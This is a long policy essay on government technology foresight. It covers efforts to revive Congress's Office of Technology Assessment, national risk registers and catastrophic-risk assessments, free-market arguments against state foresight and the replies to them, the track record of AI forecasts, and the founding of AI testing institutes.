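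Both texts still contain drafting errors. For example, the clause setting a 90-day deadline for appointing the first adviser mistakenly refers to the paragraph on removing an adviser. In July 2026, NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) listed that bill as available for introduction in both chambers, and the commission was also seeking sponsors for the Tech CONNECT Act. Neither bill appears to have been introduced since.

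### The bill of October 2026

Takano's group has continued to pursue a separate office. On 29 October 2026 it introduced a bill to rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology, with the California Republican Jay Obernolte among the sponsors. In the sponsors' statement, Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Takano said Congress could not "continue flying blind into the future".

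*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS. The deadline addresses the complaint that OTA was too slow, but it may leave a small staff little time for long studies. The bill specifies no funding, and its sponsors introduced it with only about two months left in the session.

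### Why the money never comes

Members of both parties and some free-market groups support revival, but most of the votes and signatures come from Democrats. Takano's 2019 bill attracted 50 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican. Later versions had 31 co-sponsors and then 11, and all 34 signatories of the 2025 letter were Democrats. Tillis, the main Republican supporter in the Senate, did not plan to sponsor the bill again. Some Republicans oppose any new agency because of the cost, or fear that political opponents would control it.

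Members can also endorse the idea without giving anything up, whereas an appropriation has to compete with other spending. In 2019 Congress's own budget was $4.8 billion, about 0.4% of the annual spending that appropriators divide up. The $2.5 million amendments would all have taken money from the upkeep of Capitol buildings. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that voters often think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more. Companies don't face this obstacle when they pay for advice to Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, the same amount that the 34 Democrats requested for OTA.

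The House and Senate have also backed different solutions. In 2019 the House wanted to restart OTA, while the Senate preferred to build up GAO and wait for the commissioned study. GAO benefited from the disagreement because it already had a budget. A bill authorising a new office would not give it a budget, since an authorisation only permits later spending.

Supporters have asked for less money to make the request easier to accept. But $6 million is only about an eighth of OTA's final budget, adjusted for inflation, and Graves now estimates that an equivalent office would cost close to $100 million a year. Starting small can still work. In the same year that Congress defunded OTA, it also defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. Congress revived the conference in 2009 with $1.5 million and had doubled that sum by 2019.

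### The case for relying on existing bodies

Opponents of a new office argue that Congress already has plenty of advice. It can ask GAO, CRS, the National Academies, federal agencies and universities. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, says GAO can meet "almost any congressional S&T need". A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center also called Congress one of the most advised bodies in the world, and found that the main problem was the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. The number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and a new office's reports would be of little use if nobody had time to read them.

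That is a good argument for spending any additional money on committee staff, though the Belfer Center itself also wanted a new support body for science and technology. Takano and Sean Casten, a fellow Democrat, replied in 2019 that "CRS summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates". GAO's horizon scans have since weakened this distinction. Kosar calls the GAO team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

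The growth of AI has given supporters of revival a more urgent argument. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn notes that lobbyists for AI companies are circulating draft bills among members who lack the expertise to judge them. Independent advice would help, and Congress could get it from either a larger GAO team or a new office. The better argument for a second body is that Congress nearly lost its main source of technology assessment in 2025, in a dispute over GAO's audits. A new office would also depend on annual funding, but Congress would be less likely to lose both bodies at once.

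## National risk registers and catastrophic-risk assessments since 2005

A national risk register is a government's list of dangers to the whole country, scored so that readers can compare them. A technology assessment office can study one technology at a time, but officials compiling a register must compare floods with terrorist attacks and pandemics, because the same emergency services must prepare for all of them. Britain has made a classified assessment of this kind since 2005 and has published a version of it since 2008. The 2023 public edition was the first to match the structure and content of the classified assessment, according to IEMA's *National Risk Register highlights climate and biodiversity crisis as key threats* (2023).

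### How Britain scores a danger

Under the method in the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), officials first choose a scenario, because an event such as a flood can range from a wet cellar to a city without power. They use a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of the event after they exclude highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the scenario is two weeks of flooding in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The department responsible for the subject then scores the scenario for likelihood and impact.

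Likelihood is the chance that the scenario will occur at least once within five years, or within two years if it is a malicious act such as a terrorist attack. Departments estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards from data and models. For malicious acts, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability and how vulnerable the targets are.

Impact covers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Each gets a score from 0 to 5, and officials combine the seven into one number. These are some of the scales:

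| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each step on the scales is a multiple of the one before, so one chart can show both a rail accident and a pandemic. The scales also contain a value judgement, since they give several hundred deaths the same score as a loss of several billion pounds. A government has to make some judgement of this kind when it puts different kinds of harm on one scale.

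Experts from government, industry, charities and universities then challenge the scores, pointing out uncertainties and inconsistencies. Each score also carries a confidence rating. But departments are still responsible for the risks, so they score dangers that they may later have to spend money on. The UK Government kept this arrangement after the official inquiry into Covid-19.

The published register groups the most sensitive risks and shows only each group's average scores. This protects secrets but can hide extremes, because a group of two risks with impacts of 5 and 1 appears as a 3.

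Covid-19 exposed the danger of relying on one scenario. Before 2023, the pandemic scenario in the UK's National Risk Register was an illness like influenza, and officials assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. The scenario in the latest edition (July 2026) is an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), such a pandemic has a 5–25% chance and would have a catastrophic impact.

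### What the time window does

If a hazard has the same probability p every year, the chance that it occurs at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A longer window raises that chance much more for rare hazards than for common ones:

| Window | Rare hazard (0.2% a year) | Common hazard (10% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.4% | 19% |
| 5 years | 1% | 41% |
| 50 years | 9.5% | 99.5% |

On the British scale, the rare hazard would score 2 over two or five years, but 4 over fifty. The common hazard is about 41 times as likely as the rare one over five years, but about ten times as likely over fifty. A short window therefore moves rare hazards down the list and may leave them off it. Part of this effect arises because the table shows the chance that a hazard happens at least once, not how often it happens, and the common hazard would happen about five times on average over fifty years.

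The length of the period a register covers matters even more when a risk is growing. Suppose a technology could not cause a disaster for the next five years but had a 1% chance of causing one in every year after that. A five-year register would put the likelihood of disaster at zero, although the chance over fifty years would be about 36%.

Some of Britain's scores are also hard to compare because the government assesses accidents over five years and malicious threats over two. An accident with a 0.3% yearly chance has a 1.5% chance in five years and scores 3, while a terrorist attack with the same yearly chance has a 0.6% chance in two years and scores 2. The government uses the shorter period because malicious threats change quickly. That is a sound reason not to forecast them far ahead, but the government could still convert both results to yearly rates before comparing them.

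The American *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft that reproduces a 2011 assessment, also looks five years ahead. The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson noted in 2023 that the European Commission recommends looking at least 25 to 35 years ahead. They also ranked six invented risks by expected deaths under different assumptions about the time window, discount rate and scenario severity. The order changed in seven of eight analyses. This shows how sensitive a ranking can be to these assumptions, but because the risks were imaginary, it doesn't show that any real register has its risks in the wrong order.

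### AI as a chronic risk

The UK government distinguishes acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which are long-term problems that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. Climate change is a chronic risk, and it makes little sense to ask whether it will happen in the next five years because it is already happening. The national risk register last included chronic risks in 2020, and since July 2025 the government has covered them in a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

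The analysis covers 26 risks but does not score them. Officials reviewed the evidence on each, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped its links with other risks. They published no entry on end-to-end encryption, which was still under review. Organisations can use the analysis to test their plans against several risks at once. In one example, criminals use AI to design ransomware while a shortage of skilled staff leaves firms unable to defend themselves.

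AI is one of the 26 risks. Its four-page entry discusses biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses and an AI arms race between countries. It also links AI to the acute risks of cyber attacks and attacks with weapons such as engineered pathogens. The entry warns that AI may outpace safety measures, but it includes no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would contain one. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the science department's separate AI risk register already included such scenarios, but he did not commit to adding them to the national register.

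The 2026 register has 95 risks, up from 89 the year before. The additions include a widespread IT failure like the global outage of July 2024, cyber attacks on data and water infrastructure, and interference in democracy. The accompanying guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, but notes that it can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. When departments update the assessment of an acute risk, they must now provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks affect it. The scores for cyber attacks, for example, should therefore reflect the effect of AI.

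Slow changes such as job losses belong in a chronic analysis because emergency services cannot deal with them, but a sudden loss of control over an AI system would meet the government's definition of an acute risk. The classification also affects how often officials reassess a risk. They can now update acute risks whenever the evidence changes, but the government has promised only one new chronic analysis before the end of the current parliament, which could last until 2029. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, partly fills the gap by giving policymakers several possible futures for AI. An earlier set, from 2023, was not published until April 2025.

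### The American Act of 2022 and the RAND assessment

The United States has gone further than Britain in requiring officials to assess the largest dangers. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence law. The original Senate bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (US Congress, 2022), would have created an interagency committee. The enacted version instead required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years. It defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

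The two agencies commissioned the assessment from a federally funded research centre run by RAND, a policy research organisation. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reported on six hazards:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An impact causing global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
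| Supervolcanoes | An eruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they occur; global effects uncertain |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong on natural outbreaks, little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
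| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

A supervolcanic eruption has about a 0.2% chance of occurring within the thirty-year window. The chance is about 0.03% over the five-year window Britain uses, which is well inside the lowest likelihood band.

Willis and colleagues expected AI to cause much of its harm by worsening other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. They also considered that it might destabilise governments and infrastructure, or leave humans without power over their own affairs. Their suggested precautions included human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. They suggested ways to respond to and recover from a disaster for each of the other hazards, but left this part blank for AI because they did not know what form an AI disaster would take.

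They also declined to rank the six hazards by probability. Evidence was too sparse for several of them, and they doubted that asking experts for estimates would help with very new ones. They argued that comparing an asteroid with AI by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they asked of every hazard how it could unfold, what it would do to lives, ecosystems, society and human capabilities, and what could interrupt it. A government can use this method to see where to intervene without a reliable probability, but not to decide how to divide a fixed budget between asteroids and AI.

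Willis and colleagues called for a federal research programme, more international cooperation and plans for the hazards on which there was adequate evidence. There seems to have been little public follow-up. The Act also required an addition to each federal emergency plan, with a strategy for protecting the health and safety of civilians in a catastrophe, but no such strategy appears to have been published. Congress had assigned duties to two officials who already had many others, and RAND's work was a single contracted task, so no one was left whose only job was catastrophic risk.

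### A commissioner for extreme risks

Boyd and Wilson wanted New Zealand to give someone that job. Its government keeps a national risk register, reportedly with 42 risks, but does not let the public see it. Before Covid-19, the country's pandemic plans focused on influenza, and decision makers had not considered closing the border or running managed quarantine, which turned out to be its most effective measures. In Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, they list seven qualities that a body for extreme risks would need. It should look ahead, sit at the centre of government, coordinate departments, stay out of party politics, work openly, adapt, and answer for its results. They compare eight places to put it:

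| Option | Main merit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Already exists, close to decision makers | Secretive and open to political use |
| Independent parliamentary commissioner | Free to advise, with wide powers | Government can ignore the advice |
| Parliamentary select committee | Durable, can hold inquiries | Inherently political |
| Separate commission | Independent, clearly responsible | Outside the core of government |
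| Team under the chief science adviser | Specialist skills for every ministry | Priorities change with the adviser |
| Ministry for the Future | Many experts in one place | A minister controls it |
| Auditor-General | Existing office, reports to parliament | Risk would be one task among many |
| Futures advisers in every ministry | Makes long-term thinking routine | Nobody ranks risks across government |

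Boyd and Wilson prefer a commissioner working with a select committee, with funding guaranteed by law. The commissioner would publish assessments, look for overlooked dangers and help departments with the long-term briefings that a 2020 New Zealand law requires every three years. A small country cannot prevent most global disasters, but Boyd and Wilson argue that it can stop some that might begin at home, such as a laboratory accident. It can also prepare to survive others, and New Zealand's isolation could help it through a pandemic or a nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war.

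The comparison favours the commissioner because the existing offices are judged partly on past performance and the new post on how well it could be designed. Israel's commissioner for future generations also had wide powers and a place in parliament, but the post lasted only one term. The proposal's strongest point is that one person would have to compare extreme risks, which no single ministry has reason to do.

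### Criticisms of the matrix

Registers usually show their results on a matrix of likelihood against impact. Risks in the same box can differ greatly. In the British box for a 1–5% likelihood and 41–200 deaths, the expected number of deaths ranges from about 0.4 to 10, a factor of more than 20. The highest category for deaths has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1,500 people gets the same score as one that kills 500,000.

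According to Boyd and Wilson, Kevin Kohler's 2023 comparison of nine national assessments found that Covid-19 had already exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most of them. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories of roughly the right size. Adding higher categories would be an easy fix, but Boyd and Wilson would go further and replace the risk matrix with a list ranked by expected harm.

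Such a list would be more vulnerable to another criticism, false precision. Switzerland estimated the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 five years later, after a new mathematical analysis. Britain's broad bands and confidence ratings partly address this problem, because they do not distinguish 2% from 3%. But the Swiss estimate fell by a factor of 21, enough to cross more than one band.

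Critics also object that a matrix scores each danger separately. If a power failure and a water failure each have a 5% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If half of all power failures also cut off the water, the chance of both is at least 2.5%. The British government replies that it plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, whatever the cause. Its power-cut scenario also includes the failure of water, fuel and communications. This approach works well for stockpiles and hospital beds, but less well where the right response depends on the cause. New Zealand's influenza plans, for example, had not prepared it for quarantine.

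The hardest dispute is over risks of human extinction. Boyd and Wilson examined five national assessments and found almost no global catastrophic risks in them. They argue that several such risks outweigh all the usual natural hazards combined, even over one year and counting only people alive today. In a country of five million, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction means 500 expected deaths a year, while a 1 in 10 million chance means 0.5. The argument therefore depends on a probability that RAND's researchers thought nobody could estimate reliably for AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that such forecasts mislead because people trust a number more than a description.

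Boyd and Wilson reply that registers already include other very uncertain probabilities. They do, but scientists can improve an estimate for solar storms by studying traces in tree rings, and AI has no comparable record of past catastrophes. Leaving a danger out is also risky, because officials are unlikely to prepare for one they have not assessed. A register could describe an AI catastrophe scenario and mark its likelihood as unknown, which would let departments test their plans against it without inventing a probability.

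## The limited-government case against state foresight, and the replies

Many opponents of state foresight argue that officials cannot know enough to judge a new technology in advance and have little incentive to judge it well. This argument is more practical than Robert Nozick's case for the minimal state, and a reader can accept it without sharing the view of rights on which he based that case.

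### The case against looking ahead

The argument about knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that an economy depends on knowledge of particular times and places, which millions of people hold in fragments. A shipping agent, for example, knows which vessel will sail half empty next week. No planning office can collect all these fragments, because they change daily and rarely fit into statistics. Prices pass on what people need to know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

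Hayek later added that competition discovers facts nobody would otherwise have known. This is a harder problem for a technology assessor, because some of the relevant facts do not exist yet. An assessment office in 1995 could not have learned how people would use smartphones, however many people it interviewed.

The argument about incentives comes from public-choice economics, which treats officials and politicians as people with interests of their own. William Niskanen argued in 1971 that the heads of government bureaus gain pay and prestige from larger budgets, so they push for bigger ones than the public's needs justify. In the same year, George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Both problems can arise in an assessment office. If it reports a danger, it gets hearings and press coverage, but a report that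 finds none gives legislators little reason to pay for another. The office also needs experts from the industry it studies, and some of them will hope to return there.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer turned such doubts into a policy rule that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a strong case that serious harm will follow. His main objection to precaution is that rules written to prevent the worst outcomes also prevent some of the best, and nobody sees what the public has lost. He would rely instead on courts, insurance, voluntary standards, existing law and people's ability to adapt. If a self-driving car hits a pushchair, a court can find out what the car did and whether a better sensor would have prevented the accident, which a forecaster ten years earlier could only have guessed.

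History partly supports this case. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare for advanced AI but concede that governments have been terrible at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. The government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. Winter and Bullock also think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented.

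Courts and insurers work less well when the harm is very large. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so its owners have less reason to be careful. Damages also cannot undo an irreversible harm. Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anyone would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market.

### Which argument supports which claim

Opponents of state foresight often run together three claims:

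- governments should not regulate a technology before its harms appear;
- governments cannot predict how a technology will develop;
- governments should not keep permanent staff to assess technologies.

These claims do not depend on one another. Someone who thinks forecasts are hopeless may therefore want a permanent staff to watch what happens. Someone else may find a danger easy to predict and still prefer to leave it to insurers. The arguments also carry much more weight for some claims than for others.

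| Argument | Against early rules | Against prediction | Against permanent assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is dispersed (Hayek) | Strong, especially against detailed rules | Strong | Weak if the office gathers other people's knowledge |
| Bureaus seek larger budgets (Niskanen) | Moderate | Weak: it explains exaggeration, not inability | Strong |
| Industries capture officials (Stigler) | Strong | Weak | Moderate: an office that cannot make rules is less worth capturing |
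| Precaution blocks unseen benefits (Thierer) | Strong | None: a correct forecast can still lead to a bad rule | None, unless assessment leads to rules |
| Courts and insurers judge real events (Thierer) | Strong for ordinary harms, weak for irreversible ones | None | Weak: courts also need evidence |

Only the arguments about incentives apply directly to a permanent office, and the history of such offices fits them poorly. Niskanen's theory suggests that assessment offices should keep growing, but the budget of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had passed its peak before Congress closed the office, and the Danish and Flemish parliaments stopped funding theirs. Public-choice economists can explain these closures too, since each person benefits so little from a warning that nobody lobbies for the office that issues it. But if public-choice theory can explain both growth and closure,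 the outcome depends on whether a body has organised beneficiaries, which regulators usually have and advisory offices usually lack.

Hayek's argument also has a limit, which he recognised. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted that prices do not reflect harms to people outside the transaction, such as those from factory smoke. The market will not collect information about these harms by itself, so somebody else has to.

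### Free-market supporters of a permanent office

In *Bring in the Nerds*, Graves and Kosar (2018) made a free-market case for reviving OTA. They worked at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, and cited Thierer with approval. They feared heavy-handed laws as much as Thierer did, but thought ignorance was a major cause of them. They argued that legislators will respond to a new technology whether or not they understand it, and are more likely to panic if they don't.

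Two of Graves and Kosar's examples come from Congress. In 2011, supporters of two bills against online piracy did not see that the bills would undermine work on internet security. Five years later, two senators proposed an encryption bill that security experts called technically illiterate. Graves and Kosar also mention a 2011 Nevada law that defined self-driving technology so broadly that it covered ordinary cruise control. These cases show that legislators make technical mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that Congress needs its own office. Neither the piracy bills nor the encryption bill became law, and companies, outside experts and the public raised the alarm.

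Graves and Kosar used Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge in favour of OTA. They argued that the office drew on such knowledge by bringing together experts from inside and outside government, and did not claim to hold it all itself. They also thought the risk of capture was low, because OTA's staff were mostly academic experts, its subjects ranged from energy to education, and it had no power to regulate. In these respects it differed from the Federal Robotics Commission that the law professor Ryan Calo proposed in 2014, which Thierer opposed. Their point about range implies that a body devoted to a single industry is easier to capture.

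They took more seriously the fear that OTA would encourage government intervention, and called it reasonable. They accepted that an effective office would draw Congress further into technology policy, but thought the risk worth taking because expert analysis could also calm panics and expose wasteful programmes.

Kosar developed the constitutional side of the argument the next year in *Congress’s Tech Policy Knowledge Gap*, a debate on the libertarian site Cato Unbound. The state pays for research, buys products such as face recognition software, and faces voters who demand action on drones and data, so it is likely to stay involved in technology, even though getting it out altogether would be the simplest small-government solution. Given that involvement, Kosar preferred expertise in Congress, where advisers cannot enact policy and voters can dismiss the people who do. Berin Szóka, the president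 of the think tank TechFreedom, added that the two technology regulators he dealt with had a combined budget 127 times the $6 million then proposed for OTA. On this view, anyone who wants to limit the executive should want a better-informed legislature.

The Ash Center paper by Graves and Schuman cites a 2019 letter supporting OTA, signed by several other centre-right groups, including FreedomWorks. But free-market writers were divided. Truth on the Market's *A New Office of Technology Assessment* (2019) opposed revival because it would use up money and political capital, create more revolving-door jobs and distract Congress from designing better regulation, though it also called a new OTA "unlikely to be harmful". In the Cato Unbound debate, Will Rinehart of the American Action Forum doubted that more expertise would change much, because round-the-clock news had pushed congressional offices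 away from analysis and towards publicity. Both objections are that Congress has better uses for its effort, and neither suggests that a permanent office would threaten anyone's liberty.

### How forecasts of AI turned out

AI offers a recent test of the claim about prediction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 24 October 2026) compares about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting world events), AI researchers, company leaders and Todd.

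| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
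| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

The superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, developments the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

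These results support the claim that nobody can reliably predict a technology's course. The researchers' median date for a major mathematical result was about 28 years too late, on a question in their own field. A government ministry would probably not have done better. But the comparison is limited evidence, because Todd chose which forecasts to include and some of those he graded were his own. The errors on AI's abilities are also related, because progress sped up in 2024 and many forecasters expected it to slow down again. They may be closer to one large mistake than to several separate ones.

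The direction of the forecasters' errors weakens the case against early preparation. Thierer and others warn mainly against exaggerated fears, but these forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests, so a government that waited until the expected date to prepare would have been late. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on the economy, and many rules are meant to address effects on society, not test scores.

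Governments may soon find good forecasts much easier to get. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. An official could therefore get a forecast in minutes that once took a team of superforecasters weeks. But matching the best people is not enough on a question they got badly wrong. Ministers also need conditional forecasts, such as how a licensing law would affect the number of AI companies, and Alexander lists these among the remaining challenges.

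### Why bad forecasts can favour monitoring

A large forecast error is a reason not to base policy on the forecast, but it can also be a reason to check frequently. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in one of the next ten years, each equally likely, and the public needs a safeguard only from that year on. If the government plans the safeguard for year five, people will on average spend one year unprotected, because the capability may arrive earlier, and 1.5 years under rules they do not yet need, because it may arrive later.

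Now suppose a monitoring team can see the capability coming a year ahead, and the government can set up the safeguard within that year. Both errors disappear, so the team removes 2.5 years of error on average. It would remove only about eight months if forecasters had already narrowed the date to year four, five or six, and nothing if they knew the exact year. Monitoring is therefore more useful when forecasts are less reliable.

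This only works if warning signs appear before the harm and the government can act on them in time, and neither is certain. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, so a team that reported once a year could have missed most of the change.

Todd's experience shows how repeated checking can improve forecasts. Todd had assumed that progress would partly fall back to its earlier, slower trend, and had misjudged how test scores rise, since a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports making more accurate forecasts afterwards. This is one person's account, but a standing team could correct its mistakes in the same way.

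A supporter of limited government can reply that the state does not have to do the monitoring. Much of Todd's data came from private research groups such as Epoch AI and METR. The reply is sound for public test results but weaker for information that companies keep private, such as how an unreleased model performed in safety tests or how well a company protects its models from theft. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report such information to the government. According to Winter and Bullock, compliance would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

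### Building capacity before making rules

Winter and Bullock agree that governments predict badly and should avoid heavy early rules, but they still think governments should have permanent staff. Under their policy of "radical optionality", a government keeps as many future choices open as it can. They think AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years. A government needs years to hire experts and set up secure ways of handling information, so it cannot wait to start until the need is obvious.

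They therefore want governments to collect reports from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire more experts than they currently need, and help companies guard against theft. They also want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models the rules cover. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold far faster than a legislature.

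The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's argument is that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, even on a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted, because so much is at stake. This is the weakest part of their case. A measure with a 5% chance of success is worth its cost only if success would bring benefits more than 20 times that cost. Winter and Bullock assume that it would, so their argument provides no way to choose between two measures or to recognise one that has failed. It also gives Niskanen's bureau chief a strong reason to request more money.

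Winter and Bullock also argue that unprepared governments overreact. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes the kind of abrupt intervention they fear. In 2026, it reports, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. But the United States already had an institute for testing AI, so having one does not guarantee restraint. Winter and Bullock could reply that the institute received only about a tenth of its British counterpart's funding. One episode cannot show whether such institutes make overreaction less likely.

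Other critics think this gradual approach is too slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Anthropic's chief executive for wanting transparency laws first and binding rules later, while also expecting powerful AI within one or two years. The same objection applies to Winter and Bullock if AI develops that fast, since they say institutions take years to build. But enforcing strict rules would also require expert staff, so the objection is a reason to add other measures to capacity-building rather than replace it.

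### A state too strong, too weak or too slow to change

Supporters of limited government usually worry about a state that is too strong, but Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that advanced AI could also leave it too weak. (Justin Bullock, the lead author, is not the Charlie Bullock of *Radical Optionality*.) They build on an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state and society keep each other in check. AI that equals or exceeds people at every kind of decision could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch and control everyone, or private groups could use it to become so capable that the state loses its authority.

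The proposed remedies include privacy-protecting technology, human oversight of official decisions and new ways for citizens to take part in government. The argument is theoretical and does not establish which danger is more likely, but it does show that "capacity" covers very different things. Testing AI models and publishing the results gives the state little new power over citizens, while reading their messages gives it a great deal.

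Knowing about a problem also doesn't ensure that a government can deal with it. Bullock and colleagues describe a government tax department that used software to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms it flagged did not exist, but the department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. A foresight office could have the same trouble with the ministries that receive its reports.

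Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put this kind of organisational delay at the centre of their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make testing faster while keeping it safe.

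Kapoor and colleagues also call society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Thierer shares their preference for adaptation over precaution but uses it to argue that the state should do less, whereas they think adaptation will require serious reform of institutions. They want measurements that give early warning, especially of AI systems that could automate AI research. They are founding a private non-profit to do some of this work, so their position does not by itself show that the state must do it. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) goes further on the state's role. In this joint article, people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years and people who expect slower change agree that governments should build the capacity to track AI's development.

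### Does capacity create its own demand for rules?

The most direct reply to all these middle positions is that capacity will not stay neutral. As Winter and Bullock put the objection, regulators who have a hammer may start to imagine nails. Staff who spend years studying a danger come to believe in it, and may propose rules partly because rules would give their work a purpose.

Winter and Bullock's own plan suggests how this could happen. Once companies have to report on their safety measures, the next step is to have auditors check the reports. Each step may be reasonable, but together they amount to much more than an occasional email.

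OTA's record partly supports the objection. Few of the reports covered by its 1993 internal review offered an option for a smaller federal role, although some of its other studies helped the case for spending less. An institution's founding law could counter any leaning towards intervention by requiring every report to analyse the options of doing nothing and of repealing an existing rule.

Judging the objection also requires comparing a government that has assessors with the same government without them. A legislature with no assessors still makes laws, as Graves and Kosar's examples show, and may make them in a panic. The danger of needless rules is greater when one agency both assesses a technology and regulates it, because the agency can act on its own findings, whereas an office like OTA first has to persuade a majority of elected members.

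Winter and Bullock's answer for agencies that do have such powers is oversight by elected politicians, which also takes expertise. Szóka estimated in 2019 that fewer than ten subcommittee staff oversaw each of the two technology regulators, which had more than 1,000 employees apiece, and that those staff also oversaw other agencies.

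## National institutes for testing AI since 2023

In early November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced AI, as ministers and technology executives met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. Until then, governments had relied mainly on what developers chose to tell them about whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. The new institutes could run their own tests, unlike the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress had barred from operating a laboratory.

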